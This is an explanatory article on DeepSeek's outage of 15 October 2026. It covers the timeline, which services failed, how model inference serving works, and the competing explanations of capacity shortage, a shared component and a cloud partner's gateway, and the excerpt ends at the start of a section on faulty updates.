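# DeepSeek's outage of 15 October 2026

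## What happened on 15 October 2026

On Thursday 15 October 2026, the Chinese artificial intelligence company DeepSeek had an outage of almost five hours. Its chatbot stopped answering on the web and in the mobile app, and at least part of the paid interface that lets other companies' software use its models also failed. The failures began at 08:11 Beijing time, and DeepSeek declared the service restored at 13:04. The company apologised that evening and issued credits to its paying customers. It did not give a cause, and press coverage up to early December 2026 contains no explanation from the company.

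DeepSeek is a Hangzhou start-up that builds large language models, the programs that chatbots use to read and write text. It became known for low prices and for open weights, which means it publishes its models' parameters so that others can run them on their own machines. Most people know it through its chatbot. The research firm QuestMobile put DeepSeek's monthly active users at about 129 million in June 2026, third among Chinese apps built around AI. In a ranking published ten days before the outage, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz placed DeepSeek 14th among AI apps worldwide and fifth among AI websites. Liu Xiaojie (2026) reported these figures in *DeepSeek修好了，此前崩了近5小时* for the business news outlet Yicai.

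DeepSeek also sells access to its models through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send text to a model and receive an answer. It bills this use by the token, a unit of text equal to about one Chinese character, a short English word or part of a longer one. In October 2026 the API offered two main models. V4 Pro, the larger, was released in its finished form in August, and V4.1 Flash, the cheaper, on 10 September, according to The Paper's *DeepSeek宕机5小时* (2026). V4.1 Flash is still large, with 552 billion parameters, though it uses only about 8 billion of them at a time to read and 16 billion to write, according to Tencent Tech's *38美元，DeepSeek算了一笔赚钱的账*.

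Developers use DeepSeek's models heavily, including through OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives them access to many companies' models. *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码，单卡每小时收入118元*, from the WeChat blog 大G看科技 (2026), puts DeepSeek's traffic there at about 100 trillion tokens a week by early December, more than the other nine entries in the ranking combined. An API failure at DeepSeek can affect people who have never opened its app, because a product they use relies on a DeepSeek model for some of its work.

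### Timeline

DeepSeek's public status page lists each service as working, degraded or interrupted, and carries timed updates during an incident. Nearly everything known about the timing comes from that page, mostly as reported in Caixin's *DeepSeek服务异常近5小时 9月以来故障频出* (2026) and Liu's report. The last entry below comes from Wallstreetcn's *DeepSeek发布补偿通知* (2026), which reproduced the company's notice.

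| Beijing time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:11 | First failures; DeepSeek begins investigating |
| 9:06 | DeepSeek posts that it has located the cause and is applying a fix |
| 9:08 | Chat goes from partly to fully interrupted |
| 12:49 | DeepSeek posts that it has applied a fix and is monitoring the results |
| 13:04 | DeepSeek posts that service is restored |
| 17:54 | Wallstreetcn carries DeepSeek's apology and offer of credit |

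Caixin and Liu both say the outage lasted 4 hours 52 minutes. The posted start and end times are 4 hours 53 minutes apart, but they leave out seconds, which would explain the difference. DeepSeek reported that it had found the cause 55 minutes into the outage, and reported a fix in place 3 hours 43 minutes after that.

According to Caixin, the chatbot and the two model APIs ran into trouble one after another from 8:11. Some were partly interrupted, and others were slow or error-prone, which the status page calls degraded performance. An early bulletin, Liu's *DeepSeek崩了* (2026), published at 9:09, listed chat and the V4.1 Flash API as partly interrupted, web and API performance as degraded, and the cause as unknown. It was already out of date, because DeepSeek had announced at 9:06 that it knew the cause, and chat had gone down completely at 9:08.

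DeepSeek has not explained why chat's reported status worsened two minutes after the company said a repair was under way. Engineers may have taken chat offline on purpose to carry out the repair, the fault may have spread, or staff may have corrected a label that had understated the problem for some time.

Users who messaged the chatbot got the reply "server temporarily unavailable" (服务器暂时不可用). At 10:20 a Jimu News reporter tried the phone app and the website, and neither worked, according to Hualong Net's *“DeepSeek崩了”冲上热搜！对话服务完全中断* (2026). The reporter also called the company's public phone number but could not reach anyone. By then "DeepSeek has crashed" was among the top trending topics on the social network Weibo. According to Phoenix Tech's *DeepSeek午间已修复，崩溃时长近5小时* (2026), users at first asked when the service would return, but as the morning went on they posted worries about unfinished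 work, and one wrote of being in tears. Phoenix Tech also complained that DeepSeek had posted no prominent notice and had left its updates on a status page that few users would think to look for.

Chat was still down at 11:30. Soon after 13:00, reporters at Phoenix Tech and Yicai tested the service and found it working again. Yicai's *DeepSeek恢复服务* (2026) reported that both the website and the app worked. These tests are the only evidence of the recovery that does not come from DeepSeek.

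### Which services failed, and how far

For most of the morning, the heading on the status page was "DeepSeek web/API service partly interrupted". Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek崩了3小时仍未修复，年内已发生多次故障*, reported that heading at 11:49 and also wrote that every message sent to the chatbot returned an error.

The two are compatible because DeepSeek rates the incident and the individual services separately. The heading applied to web and API services as a group, while chat and each model's API had their own lines underneath. Chat was fully interrupted but the APIs were only partly interrupted, so the group as a whole was "partly" interrupted.

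DeepSeek does have a stronger heading to hand. On 16 December 2025 DeepSeek (2025) titled an incident "Web/API Service Not Available". It has gone on using the milder one for failures that stopped chat, though. When reporters found the chatbot unusable on 3 November 2026, and again on 7 November, the heading both times was "partly interrupted", according to Liu's *DeepSeek崩了* (November 2026) and TMTPost's *DeepSeek再次出现网页/API部分中断*. The heading is a poor guide to what chatbot users lost. (On those two days the chatbot showed a different error, "server busy, please try again later".)

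It is less clear how much of the API failed. In its notice to customers, DeepSeek described the API as unavailable for the whole period from 8:11 to 13:04 and did not distinguish between models. Its status page listed the APIs as partly interrupted or degraded. Part of this conflict comes from translation. The Chinese phrase in the notice, 无法正常使用, literally means "could not be used normally", which can describe a service that is down or one that works badly. The second reading agrees with the status page. Most likely, many API requests failed or stalled while some got through, but DeepSeek published no figure for the share that failed, so a customer's own logs would be better evidence than anything the company released.

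Reports also disagree on the name of one of the models. Liu's two longer articles that day listed a "V4.1 Pro" API, as did Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Suffers Nearly Five-Hour AI Service Outage* (2026). Caixin, Phoenix Tech, Jimu News and TechNode's *DeepSeek implements fix after partial outage affects chat and API services* (2026) all listed V4 Pro. "V4.1 Pro" is almost certainly a mistake at Yicai, because The Paper's list of the year's releases doesn't include it and Liu listed the V4 Pro API when the service failed again in November. The affected services were therefore the chatbot, the V4 Pro API and the V4.1 Flash API. Jimu News also counted "one other component" on the status page, but none of the reports names it.

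### How a request travels

Inference is the use of a model to answer requests after it has learned through training. Five days after the outage, DeepSeek published much of its own inference software as DeepInfer, along with a description of the system the software runs on. The description covers V4.1 Flash, and V4 Pro may run somewhat differently, but it is detailed enough to follow a single request. For example, an office worker might paste a long contract into a DeepSeek service and ask for a summary.

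The request first arrives at a gateway. In hosted services of this kind, the gateway checks the user's identity, through a login for a chatbot or a secret key for an API, then applies any usage limits and passes the request on. Other software turns the text into tokens, because the model works only on tokens. Global Times' *DeepSeek announces open-sourcing inference framework DeepInfer to reduce compute costs, energy consumption* (2026) reported that DeepSeek published its own version of this software alongside DeepInfer.

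A scheduler then assigns the request to machines that have room for it. This is a large job, as DeepSeek put the throughput of a single cluster at 155 trillion tokens a day. Two different groups of machines handle each request. According to Bu in *DeepSeek全面开源推理框架*, ordinary servers, each with eight processor cards, process the prompt (here, the contract and the question), and much bigger units of 64 to 128 linked cards generate the answer.

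DeepSeek uses separate machines for reading prompts and writing replies because the two tasks need different kinds of computation. A model can process a long prompt in large blocks, which takes a lot of computation at once, but it has to write the reply step by step because each new token depends on those before it. Separating the tasks lets DeepSeek tune one group of machines to start replies quickly and the other to produce the rest at a steady pace. The system automatically adjusts the ratio of the two groups as traffic changes.

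Before the reading machines start on the contract, the system checks for saved results from an earlier reading. If the worker asked about the same contract an hour ago, those results are probably still stored in a cache, and the model has to read only the new question. DeepSeek keeps the main cache on a separate storage system of about 100 pebibytes (a pebibyte is roughly a million gigabytes). Bu said results stay there for three days for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in many steps, and seven days for chatbot conversations. A smaller cache in the machines' own memory keeps results for about three minutes.

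According to DeepSeek, 97.2% of the text its system receives is already in the cache, mainly because chatbots and agents resend the whole conversation with each new message. DeepSeek therefore charges less for cached text. 大G看科技 gave the prices as 1 yuan per million tokens for new text and 0.02 yuan for cached text.

The writing machines then produce the summary token by token, and the system turns the tokens back into text and sends it out as they arrive. This is normally quick. *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元* (Zhao, 2026) reports DeepSeek's measurements for V4.1 Flash on Huawei hardware, with prompts averaging about 98,000 tokens. Half of all requests got their first token within 277 milliseconds, and nine in ten within 459 milliseconds. The rest of each answer came at about 138 tokens a second.

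A failure at almost any of these stages can look the same to the user, who sees an error and no answer whether the gateway rejects the request, the scheduler cannot place it or the reading machines never get to it. The chatbot and the API could also have separate entrances but share a scheduler, a cache or a pool of machines, so one fault there would bring down both. The message "Server temporarily unavailable" does not show which of these happened.

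### What DeepSeek disclosed

On the day, DeepSeek communicated through brief status updates and one notice. The updates followed a set form. In the December 2025 incident, the company posted "investigating" at 17:11, "identified" at 17:18, "monitoring" at 17:29 and "resolved" at 17:47, each with a stock sentence. The sentence for "identified" was "The issue has been identified and a fix is being implemented."

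Chinese reports quoted the 9:06 update as 已定位原因, "cause located", which Yicai Global's English version rendered as "root cause". If the update used standard wording, the engineers may have known only which part of the system was failing, and not yet why. The long wait that followed is consistent with that reading, but also with a fault that the engineers understood well and could not repair quickly.

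In the notice, on its platform for developers, DeepSeek gave the start and end times of the failure, apologised, and returned a week of API spending as credit. It also promised to remove "single-point dependencies", which are components with no substitute, whose failure stops everything that relies on them. The notice did not give the cause, the component that had failed, the dependencies the company meant to remove, or the number of customers or requests affected. It did not mention the chatbot, although chat was the only service that DeepSeek had listed as fully interrupted.

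After service returned, DeepSeek's chatbot told people who asked about the outage that its servers could not cope with so many users and that there might also have been worldwide instability in AI services, according to China News Jingwei's *崩了5个小时才修好，DeepSeek怎么了？* (2026). This reply deserves no weight as evidence, because there is no sign that the model had access to the company's engineering records, and a chatbot asked why it was down will usually produce a plausible answer whether or not it has any information. Still, a telecoms specialist whom China News Jingwei interviewed took the reply into account when choosing between possible causes.

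DeepSeek had not replied to Yicai's questions by the time Yicai published, and it declined to comment to The Paper, whose article came out on 16 October. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Offers Compensation After Nearly Five-Hour Outage* (2026), published the same day, reported that the cause was still unknown.

DeepSeek has since been open about other parts of its operation. It released DeepInfer on 20 October with figures for traffic and revenue per processor card, and on 1 December it published the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Huawei's chips. Press accounts of the two releases mention no explanation of the outage. Outsiders cannot look for the fault in the code either, because DeepSeek withheld several parts that connect the system. *一张卡每小时收入38美元！DeepSeek开源推理框架并披露账本* (Liu, 2026) lists among the missing parts the cache system, the software that coordinates the separate reading and writing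 machines, and the balancing of load between copies of the model. Tencent Tech attributed the gaps to some components' close ties to DeepSeek's internal infrastructure. When the service failed again on 3 November, Phoenix Tech's *DeepSeek服务已恢复，今年以来至少已有10次大范围故障* (2026) reviewed the October outage but gave no cause for it.

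## The case that DeepSeek ran short of computing power

The most common explanation for the outage is that demand had outgrown DeepSeek's machines. On this view, the company had almost no spare capacity to absorb a rise in traffic or a breakdown, and on the morning of 15 October it received more requests than it could process.

Commentators held this view with varying confidence. Wallstreetcn's *Deepseek服务器宕机，中断3小时仍未恢复* (2026), published at 11:46 while chat was still down, was the firmest. It called a serious imbalance between the supply of and demand for computing power the core problem, but offered no evidence specific to that morning. Three minutes later, Liu wrote at Yicai that the crash "may" have come from a problem with computing supply, citing unnamed industry analysis.

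Tian Feng, who heads a Chinese research institute, told The Paper that DeepSeek's spare capacity was "not ample". Tian inferred this from the company's request limits and pricing, and did not say that a shortage alone had caused the outage. In the same article, an unnamed executive at an AI cloud company said that extreme scarcity of computing power was "of course" at the root of the interruption, but thought that better operations could have made it less severe. Neither claimed to have seen DeepSeek's internal records.

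### How overload stops a model service

A machine that runs a language model needs fast memory as well as processing power. The model fills part of that memory, and the rest holds stored results for conversations in progress. These results grow with every token the model reads or writes. Requests on the same machine share the space, so when it is full, a new request has to wait for another to finish.

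Waiting times rise faster than load. In the simplest textbook queue, with one server and requests arriving at random, the average time from arrival to completion is the average working time divided by the unused share of capacity. If requests need one second of work on average, they take an average of two seconds to complete when the server is busy half the time, ten seconds at 90% and a hundred seconds at 99%. Large pools of machines keep waits shorter because a request can go to whichever machine is free first, but they also slow down sharply near full capacity.

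When requests arrive faster than a service can complete them, the queue keeps growing. Suppose a service can complete 1,000 requests a second and 1,100 arrive. The backlog grows by 100 requests every second, so after ten minutes 60,000 are waiting and a new request has to wait a minute for its turn. Many programs give up at about that point. If the machines keep processing the abandoned requests in order of arrival, every answer from then on comes too late to use. Demand only 10% above capacity can therefore leave users with no usable answers, even though the machines are fully busy.

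### Request limits and load shedding

Operators can prevent this kind of collapse with rate limits, which cap how much one customer can send, and load shedding, which refuses some requests on arrival when the system is too busy so that it can finish the others. In the example above, refusing 100 requests a second would give about 9% of users an error, and the rest would get answers at close to normal speed. A well-protected service that runs short of machines should therefore become slow or patchy rather than stop.

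DeepSeek limits how many requests an account can have in progress at once. In late November 2026, its developer documentation page *Rate Limit & Isolation* listed limits of 2,500 for the Flash model and 500 for V4 Pro. Requests above the limit get error 429, the standard web code for too many requests. Requests within it may have to wait, and the server closes the connection if the model has not started work after ten minutes. The Flash limit was in place before the outage, since rgb.ir's *The DeepSeek V4 family* listed the same figure in August.

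These limits apply to each account, not to the total, so a thousand accounts could together have 2.5 million Flash requests in progress without breaking the rules. To survive a general surge, DeepSeek would also need load shedding, and its documentation does not describe any beyond the ten-minute cut-off.

DeepSeek's API limits are poor evidence of a shortage, because nearly every provider has them. In January 2025, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that DeepSeek's was the only hosted language-model API he had seen without a limit (*DeepSeek API Docs*, 2025). DeepSeek warned at the time that requests might be slow when its servers were under heavy load. It has since introduced limits, and by late November 2026 it was offering higher ones at no extra charge to customers who could show a need.

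Tian relied on a much tighter limit. During the trial of V4.1 Flash in September, each account could have only 20 requests in progress, less than a hundredth of the later figure. Companies often run trials on a small set of machines, so this limit is weaker evidence of scarcity than it would be for a finished product. The trial also ended with the model's release on 10 September, five weeks before the outage.

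The pattern of failure on 15 October only partly resembles controlled overload. The APIs were partly interrupted or degraded, as expected when a service turns some requests away, but chat failed completely. DeepSeek may have cut off chat on purpose to keep machines free for its API customers, who pay per token. Chat's status changed to fully interrupted at 9:08, just as the working day was getting busy, which would fit that explanation. If DeepSeek did not cut off chat on purpose, either its overload protections failed or something other than overload stopped the chatbot.

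### Chip supply and prices

DeepSeek has acknowledged shortages of computing power before. In early February 2025, soon after its chatbot became popular worldwide, it stopped developers from adding money to their API accounts and blamed "server resource constraints", according to the blog Awesome Capital (2025). It reopened payments after more than two weeks. The next day it introduced night-time discounts of up to 75% to reduce spikes in demand, as BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported.

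The problem came up again with V4, which DeepSeek released in preview on 24 April 2026. According to Digital Pakistan, which drew on a Reuters report, the company said V4 Pro would cost up to 12 times as much as the smaller V4 Flash because of limited high-end computing capacity. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek expected to lower the price later in the year as Huawei made more Ascend 950 AI processors. In May, DeepSeek made a promotional 75% discount on V4 Pro permanent, but did not confirm whether better chip supply was the reason.

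DeepSeek then began to charge more at busy times. In an email to developers on 29 June, it announced that API prices would double between 9:00 and 12:00 and between 14:00 and 18:00 Beijing time. It said the aim was to allocate resources more reasonably and make the service more stable, according to Liu's *DeepSeek即将实行峰谷定价* (2026). The change was due in mid-July but took effect on 17 August, at much higher prices than those in the email.

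| V4 Pro, yuan per million tokens written | Peak hours | Other hours |
|---|---|---|
| List price at launch, April 2026 | 24 | 24 |
| Permanent discount, May 2026 | 6 | 6 |
| Plan announced on 29 June 2026 | 12 | 6 |
| Prices from 17 August 2026 | 27 | 13.5 |

The August figures, from the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, are 2.25 times those in the June plan, as are the August prices for written text on V4 Flash. Even customers who moved all their work to quiet hours paid more than twice what they had paid before. When DeepSeek announced the new prices on 13 August, the only reason it gave was "to allocate resources more reasonably" (*Change Log*, 2026). It later extended the lower rate to weekends, saying this would help it balance computing capacity and keep the service stable.

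Peak pricing is the best public evidence that DeepSeek's machines were under strain on weekdays. A company with plenty of idle machines gains little by persuading customers to come back at night. The size of the price increase is harder to interpret, because DeepSeek had other reasons to want more revenue. Rai (2026), in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*, noted that the company was raising a large amount of money and preparing to list its shares, and that its founder would have to meet investors' expectations while paying for costly infrastructure.

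One of DeepSeek's resellers, APIYI (2026), told its customers on 15 August that it covered "official capacity shortfalls" by sending requests to BytePlus and Alibaba Cloud, cloud companies that also run DeepSeek's models. APIYI was explaining why it would charge the peak price all day, so it had a reason to emphasise the shortfalls. It did not say how large or frequent they were.

All this evidence dates from at least two months before the outage, and in the meantime DeepSeek had replaced its most heavily used model. When DeepSeek (2026) released V4.1 Flash on 10 September, it said the new model needed a quarter as much fast memory for stored results as the previous generation. Where memory is the bottleneck, a machine that had room for 40 long conversations could then hold about 160. DeepSeek also cut its API prices that day, which would be odd if it could not serve its existing customers.

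However, DeepSeek gave up some of the potential saving by keeping its larger model, V4 Pro, running in response to user demand. It had planned to retire V4 Pro on 14 September and send all its traffic to V4.1 Flash. Instead, V4 Pro went on using machines that could have served V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek has not published how many machines each model had in October, or how busy they were.

### Growth in demand

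In early September 2026, DeepSeek advertised about 150 jobs for engineers to build and maintain its back-end systems, the software behind its products. Outsiders estimated that the company had 300 to 500 employees at the time. Tianyi Cui, who leads one of its product teams, explained that the numbers of users, requests, machines and training jobs were all rising sharply, and that the existing systems would gradually become unable to handle future volumes. Long reported these remarks for Wallstreetcn in *DeepSeek大扩招！一口气开放150个后端/服务端工程师岗位*.

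Cui's account supports the idea that growth was straining the service, but it describes a shortage of engineers and suitable software. A company with enough processors can still have a scheduler or database that fails under a larger load.

DeepSeek advertised again on 3 October, this time for its "elastic computing" team. According to QbitAI's *DeepSeek扩招！弹性计算团队大量HC，尤其需要资深工程师*, the team runs sandboxes, which are isolated computer environments where AI agents practise tasks during training. A single installation has about 160 servers and 30,000 ordinary processor cores, and can run more than 380,000 sandboxes at once. None of that equipment is used to answer users' questions, so the hiring is weak evidence of a shortage of the machines that are.

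The most widely quoted demand figures come from the marketplace OpenRouter. China Newsweek's *一个月崩了8次，活儿都没法干了* (2026) reported that V4 Flash processed 7.22 trillion tokens there in the week of 27 July to 2 August, and that its successor, V4.1 Flash, processed 33.6 trillion in the week of 19 to 25 October. The magazine cited this more than fourfold increase as one reason for DeepSeek's frequent failures.

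The larger figure cannot help explain the outage on 15 October because it covers the following week, when usage on OpenRouter surged. China Newsweek reported that this figure was 801% higher than the previous week's. That implies about 3.7 trillion tokens for 12 to 18 October, the week of the outage, or roughly half the July figure for the older model. The five hours lost to the outage were only about 3% of the week, far too little to account for the difference.

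OpenRouter's figures also cover only a small part of DeepSeek's traffic. Even 33.6 trillion tokens a week is 4.8 trillion a day, about 3% of the 155 trillion a day that DeepSeek later reported for a single cluster. Some of OpenRouter's traffic may not reach DeepSeek, because other companies can run the same models. Demand through the chatbot or from direct API customers could have risen sharply before 15 October without showing up in these figures.

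China Newsweek also compared national demand and supply, using figures from the industry ministry. Daily token use in China rose from 100 billion in early 2024 to 500 trillion in June 2026, about 5,000 times as much, while computing capacity for AI only tripled. The magazine took this as a sign that the problem went well beyond DeepSeek. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because newer models need less computation per token and cached text needs very little. Nearly all the text DeepSeek receives is already in its cache.

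### The chatbot's own explanation

DeepSeek's chatbot also gave overloaded servers as the cause, but there is no sign that it had inside information. Its training ended before the outage, so any information it had about that morning must have come from hidden instructions supplied by DeepSeek or from the web. The web is the more likely source, because the company gave no such explanation anywhere else.

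DeepSeek's app can search the internet, and by the time chat came back, news sites had spent more than an hour blaming the outage on a shortage of computing power. If the chatbot took its explanation from those articles, it was repeating the journalists' guess. Even without a search, it could easily have given overloaded servers as the cause, because its training text probably includes many complaints about DeepSeek's earlier capacity problems.

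The telecoms specialist who spoke to China News Jingwei first suggested that the outage was caused by either too many simultaneous requests or a mistake that damaged the system's configuration. After considering the chatbot's answer, the specialist thought a fault in the scheduling of computing power was more likely. This differs from a shortage because a broken scheduler can leave machines idle while requests fail.

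Liu Xingliang, who heads the internet research firm DCCI, was more careful in the same article. Liu listed traffic surges, infrastructure faults and update problems among the usual causes of such failures, and advised waiting for DeepSeek to disclose the cause.

### Does a shortage fit the timing?

The failures began at 8:11, 49 minutes before the start of peak pricing. DeepSeek presumably chose its peak hours from its own traffic records, so it must have expected the heaviest load later in the morning and in the afternoon. China Newsweek's list of incidents from the status page has none on 13 or 14 October, both ordinary working days, so the service had apparently got through two full days of peak hours before it failed at a quieter time.

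An early overload is still possible. The trouble started at 17:11 the previous day in California, so American users were still at work. Customers with large jobs also had a reason to run them before the price doubled at 9:00. If DeepSeek uses some of its serving machines for training overnight, as some operators do, a delay in returning them could have left the service short of computing power at the start of the day. There is no public evidence that any of this happened on 15 October.

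The recovery gives some support to both sides. DeepSeek reported a fix at 12:49, during the lunch break, when demand had probably dropped and a service that was simply overloaded might well recover. But the afternoon peak began at 14:00, less than an hour after DeepSeek declared the service restored, and China Newsweek's list shows no second incident that day. If the only problem had been too few machines, the outage should have returned that afternoon, unless DeepSeek had fixed it by moving in machines from other work.

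DeepSeek's announcement at 9:06 that it had located the cause does little to distinguish a shortage of computing power from a broken part. Engineers can recognise overload within minutes from their monitoring screens, but 55 minutes is also a reasonable time to find a broken part. The long repair is harder to explain by a shortage alone, because turning away some requests (load shedding) can quickly restore a reduced service.

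The apology is stronger evidence against a shortage. DeepSeek promised to remove single-point dependencies and did not mention demand, capacity or new machines. It had been willing to blame a lack of servers in February 2025, and excess demand is a more flattering explanation than a weakness in the system's design. If demand had been the main cause, the company would have had little reason to hide it. Two days after the outage it also put a new version of V4.1 Flash into service and opened its search engine to developers, which does not suggest an acute lack of machines. (The new version did write shorter answers, so it may have reduced the load.)

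### How thin slack makes a fault worse

These objections don't rule out a more modest version of the theory, in which something else failed first and DeepSeek had too little spare capacity to absorb the loss. If a pool of machines running at 70% of capacity loses a tenth of its machines, the load on the rest rises to about 78%, and users may not notice. At 95%, the same loss raises the load to about 106%, and the queue starts to grow. Users who press "retry" and caches that have lost their contents then add to the load.

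This would explain how trouble could start before the busiest hours and get worse as people arrived at work. It would also fit an apology about single-point dependencies, because DeepSeek would have been describing the part that failed first.

Tian suggested that testing new models could also use up DeepSeek's spare capacity. If the company tests them on the same machines that serve its users, it has to fit another model of several hundred billion parameters into a nearly full data centre to prepare a release. DeepSeek released its new version on 17 October, after Tian made this suggestion, and may well have been testing it on the morning of the outage. It is unknown whether any such tests shared machines with the public service.

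The cloud executive's criticism applies here too. Rate limits and circuit breakers, which stop sending requests to a failing part, are meant to keep a local fault from spreading through a busy system. If a lack of spare capacity did turn a small fault into a five-hour outage, DeepSeek could have prevented it either with these safeguards or by buying more machines.

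## The case that a component, a change or an attack was to blame

A lack of spare capacity can make a fault worse, but something still has to go wrong first. DeepSeek's apology and the people who commented on the outage suggest four possibilities: a component that chat and both APIs relied on, a gateway at a cloud partner, a mistake or faulty update, and an attack. These can overlap, since a partner's gateway may itself be a component without a substitute, and an engineer's mistake may break it.

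### How model services usually fail

In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Microsoft engineers Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) sorted 156 serious incidents from April to June 2025 by root cause.

| Root cause | Incidents | Share | Most common forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference engine (the software that runs the model) | 94 | 60% | Requests timing out, machines running out of resources |
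| Infrastructure | 31 | 20% | Wrong deployment settings, faulty machines |
| Model configuration | 25 | 16% | Wrong or missing headers, the labels attached to each request |
| Operations | 6 | 4% | Faults during rollouts |

The paper attributes most of the engine failures to slow responses and a lack of processor capacity, which gives general support to the shortage theory. Mistakes in settings (wrong deployment settings, bad headers and faulty rollouts) were also common, accounting for about 30 incidents, or one in five.

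DeepSeek's outage was unusual compared with the incidents in the Microsoft data, because it hit three services and two models at once. Of those 156 incidents, 150 affected a single endpoint, the address through which customers reach a particular model. The paper does not break down the other six by cause. It also covers only the middle grades of severity, 2 and 2.5 on a scale where 0 is the worst, so its figures describe everyday failures better than very large ones.

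A larger outage at OpenAI shows how several causes can combine. On 11 December 2024, ChatGPT and the company's API were disrupted for more than four hours. In its public report, OpenAI traced the outage to a new monitoring program it had installed across its machines. The program sent so many requests to the software managing those machines that the software stopped responding, and other services could then no longer find one another. OpenAI had tested the program, but not on a cluster large enough to reveal the problem. The overload also prevented engineers from reaching the controls they needed to remove the program. An outsider could have blamed the outage on a bad update, a shared component or an overload, and each explanation would have been partly right.

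Companies often disclose much less. On 23 June 2025, OpenAI's login and sign-up pages, its o3 model and its deep research tool failed together for about an hour and a half. OpenAI's *Increased login and signup errors* (2025) gives the times but no cause. The simultaneous failures suggest that these functions shared a component, but outsiders can't tell which.

### A component that chat and the APIs shared

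DeepSeek came closest to naming a cause in its notice to customers. In the text Wallstreetcn reproduced, the company said it had begun a full check of the service's stability and a thorough overhaul. It said it would review and remove its single-point dependencies and prevent similar problems. Yicai Global translated this as if the overhaul were already finished, but the Chinese verb, 启动, means only that it had started.

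A component that works 99.9% of the time is down for nearly nine hours a year. If a second copy can take over at once, and the two fail independently, both are down together for only about 30 seconds a year. The benefit mostly disappears if one bad setting or one surge of traffic can break both copies.

The notice suggests that a component without a substitute contributed to the outage, because DeepSeek offered its removal as the way to stop "the same kind" of problem. The company did not say whether that component failed first or only allowed another fault to spread. It may have meant one component or many, as Chinese nouns do not mark the plural. It may also have meant an outside supplier, since the verb 剥离 ("strip away") suits ending a reliance on someone else at least as well as adding a spare. Promising to look for single points of failure is a fairly standard response to a large outage,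 so DeepSeek may have done so before it understood everything that had gone wrong.

Shortly after 13:00 on the day of the outage, Phoenix Tech warned that nobody could infer a particular defect in DeepSeek's architecture from the outage and the public record of earlier ones. That was fair at the time, but DeepSeek issued its notice almost five hours later, and the promise in it makes the shared-component theory better supported than any of the other theories.

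Several components could stop chat and both APIs together. The account system is one, but its failure does not match the reports from that morning well. When it fails, people who are logged out usually can't get back in. This happened on 13 May 2025, when DeepSeek (2025) reported that chat was working again but that users could not log back in and might be unable to load old conversations. On 15 October 2026, however, Wallstreetcn reported that logging in again did not solve the problem, nor did changing networks or devices. This suggests that users could still log in.

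A network fault inside China is also unlikely. Users in Luxembourg, Poland and New York reported slow or missing answers, according to DoNews's *DeepSeek 出现全球服务宕机，5小时后才恢复* (2026). The fault was probably in DeepSeek's own systems or in something close to them.

The scheduler is a better candidate. If one scheduler assigns work for both models, its failure would cut off both at once. A fault in a settings store that every service reads would have a similar effect. If the store sent out wrong addresses or limits, each service would fail when it next loaded them, which would fit Caixin's report that the services went wrong one after another.

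The cache could also have caused a general failure without any rise in demand. Normally, 97.2% of incoming text is already in the cache, so DeepSeek's machines have to read only 2.8%. If the whole cache became unavailable, they would have to read all the incoming text, about 36 times as much as usual. No operator keeps that much spare capacity. To users, and perhaps at first to engineers, this would look like a severe shortage of computing power. It would explain the failure of both models only if their saved results were on the same storage system, and DeepSeek has not said whether they are.

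The main reason to suspect a fault in a shared component is that the 15 October outage also affected V4 Pro. An incident three days earlier, on 12 October, had affected chat and the V4.1 Flash API but not V4 Pro, according to Wallstreetcn. That pattern fits a fault limited to the V4.1 Flash machines, as the chatbot ran on V4.1 Flash by 17 October at the latest. But early reports of the 15 October outage listed only chat and V4.1 Flash among the interrupted services, and V4 Pro appeared in later ones. The trouble may have started with V4.1 Flash and reached V4 Pro when customers switched to it, in which case the two models need not have shared a faulty component.

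DeepSeek's services can fail separately. IsAIDownNow's *DeepSeek problems on 25 November 2026* (2026) lists three minutes of poor performance on the V4 Pro API and nothing else. The site's reports for 1, 3 and 4 December describe short faults in the developer platform, chat and the search API, one at a time.

DeepSeek had faults in single services before October too, so the overhaul may not explain the later ones. The three services that failed on 15 October had also failed together on 2 October, for about two hours. They failed together again on 3 and 7 November, as EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Applies Fix After Nov. 7 Chat and API Service Disruption* (2026) reported. Either DeepSeek had not yet removed the component responsible, which would be unsurprising after three weeks, or these outages had a different cause. A general shortage of machines would produce the same pattern.

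### A cloud partner's gateway

An unnamed employee of another AI company told China News Jingwei that the problem might lie outside DeepSeek, in the layer that schedules inference, and specifically in a gateway at some of its cloud partners.

A company that rents machines from a cloud provider may have to route requests to them through the provider's gateway. If the gateway fails, the machines still work but nobody can reach them. The company's engineers may find the fault quickly but be unable to repair it, because the gateway belongs to the provider. They can redirect traffic to their own machines only if those have spare capacity.

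This would explain why DeepSeek located the problem within an hour but needed much longer to fix it. It would also explain why some API requests apparently got through, if DeepSeek sent only part of its traffic to the partner. The telecoms specialist in the same article took a similar view, calling a scheduling failure an infrastructure fault in the supply chain, but drew on the chatbot's unreliable explanation.

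But the employee did not name a partner or say how much of DeepSeek's traffic went through one. The press reports on the outage do not mention a fault at any cloud company that morning, but a gateway used only by DeepSeek could have failed without anyone else noticing. DeepSeek wrote that "our service system" had failed. Blaming a supplier would have been less embarrassing, though a contract or a wish to stay on good terms with the supplier might have stopped DeepSeek from doing so.

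The employee argued that the outage had lasted too long for a bug of DeepSeek's own, which the company "should" have been able to fix quickly. Evidence from other companies is against this. OpenAI's outage of December 2024 was caused by its own update and lasted almost as long as DeepSeek's. At Microsoft, Ranganathan and colleagues found that a quarter of incidents in April 2025 took more than about 32 hours to bring under control, and a quarter of those in May took more than about 49. These times are not a fair forecast for DeepSeek, because many of the incidents were less urgent than a total loss of chat, and engineers handled almost half of them just by monitoring. But they show that a company can take a long time to deal with faults in a system it runs itself.

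Even if external faults tend to last longer, a long outage may still be more likely to have an internal cause. For example, if nine in ten faults were internal, and one in ten internal faults and one in three external faults lasted more than four hours, then 300 faults would include 27 long internal ones and only 10 long external ones. These numbers are invented, but the employee's inference works only if external faults are common, and there is no public evidence that they are at DeepSeek.

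The Microsoft study does not establish how common such faults are. Only about one of its 156 incidents was a scheduling fault, and another came from badly balanced traffic. But Microsoft ran the service on its own cloud, so no outside cloud partner could have caused any of the incidents.

### A mistake or a faulty update

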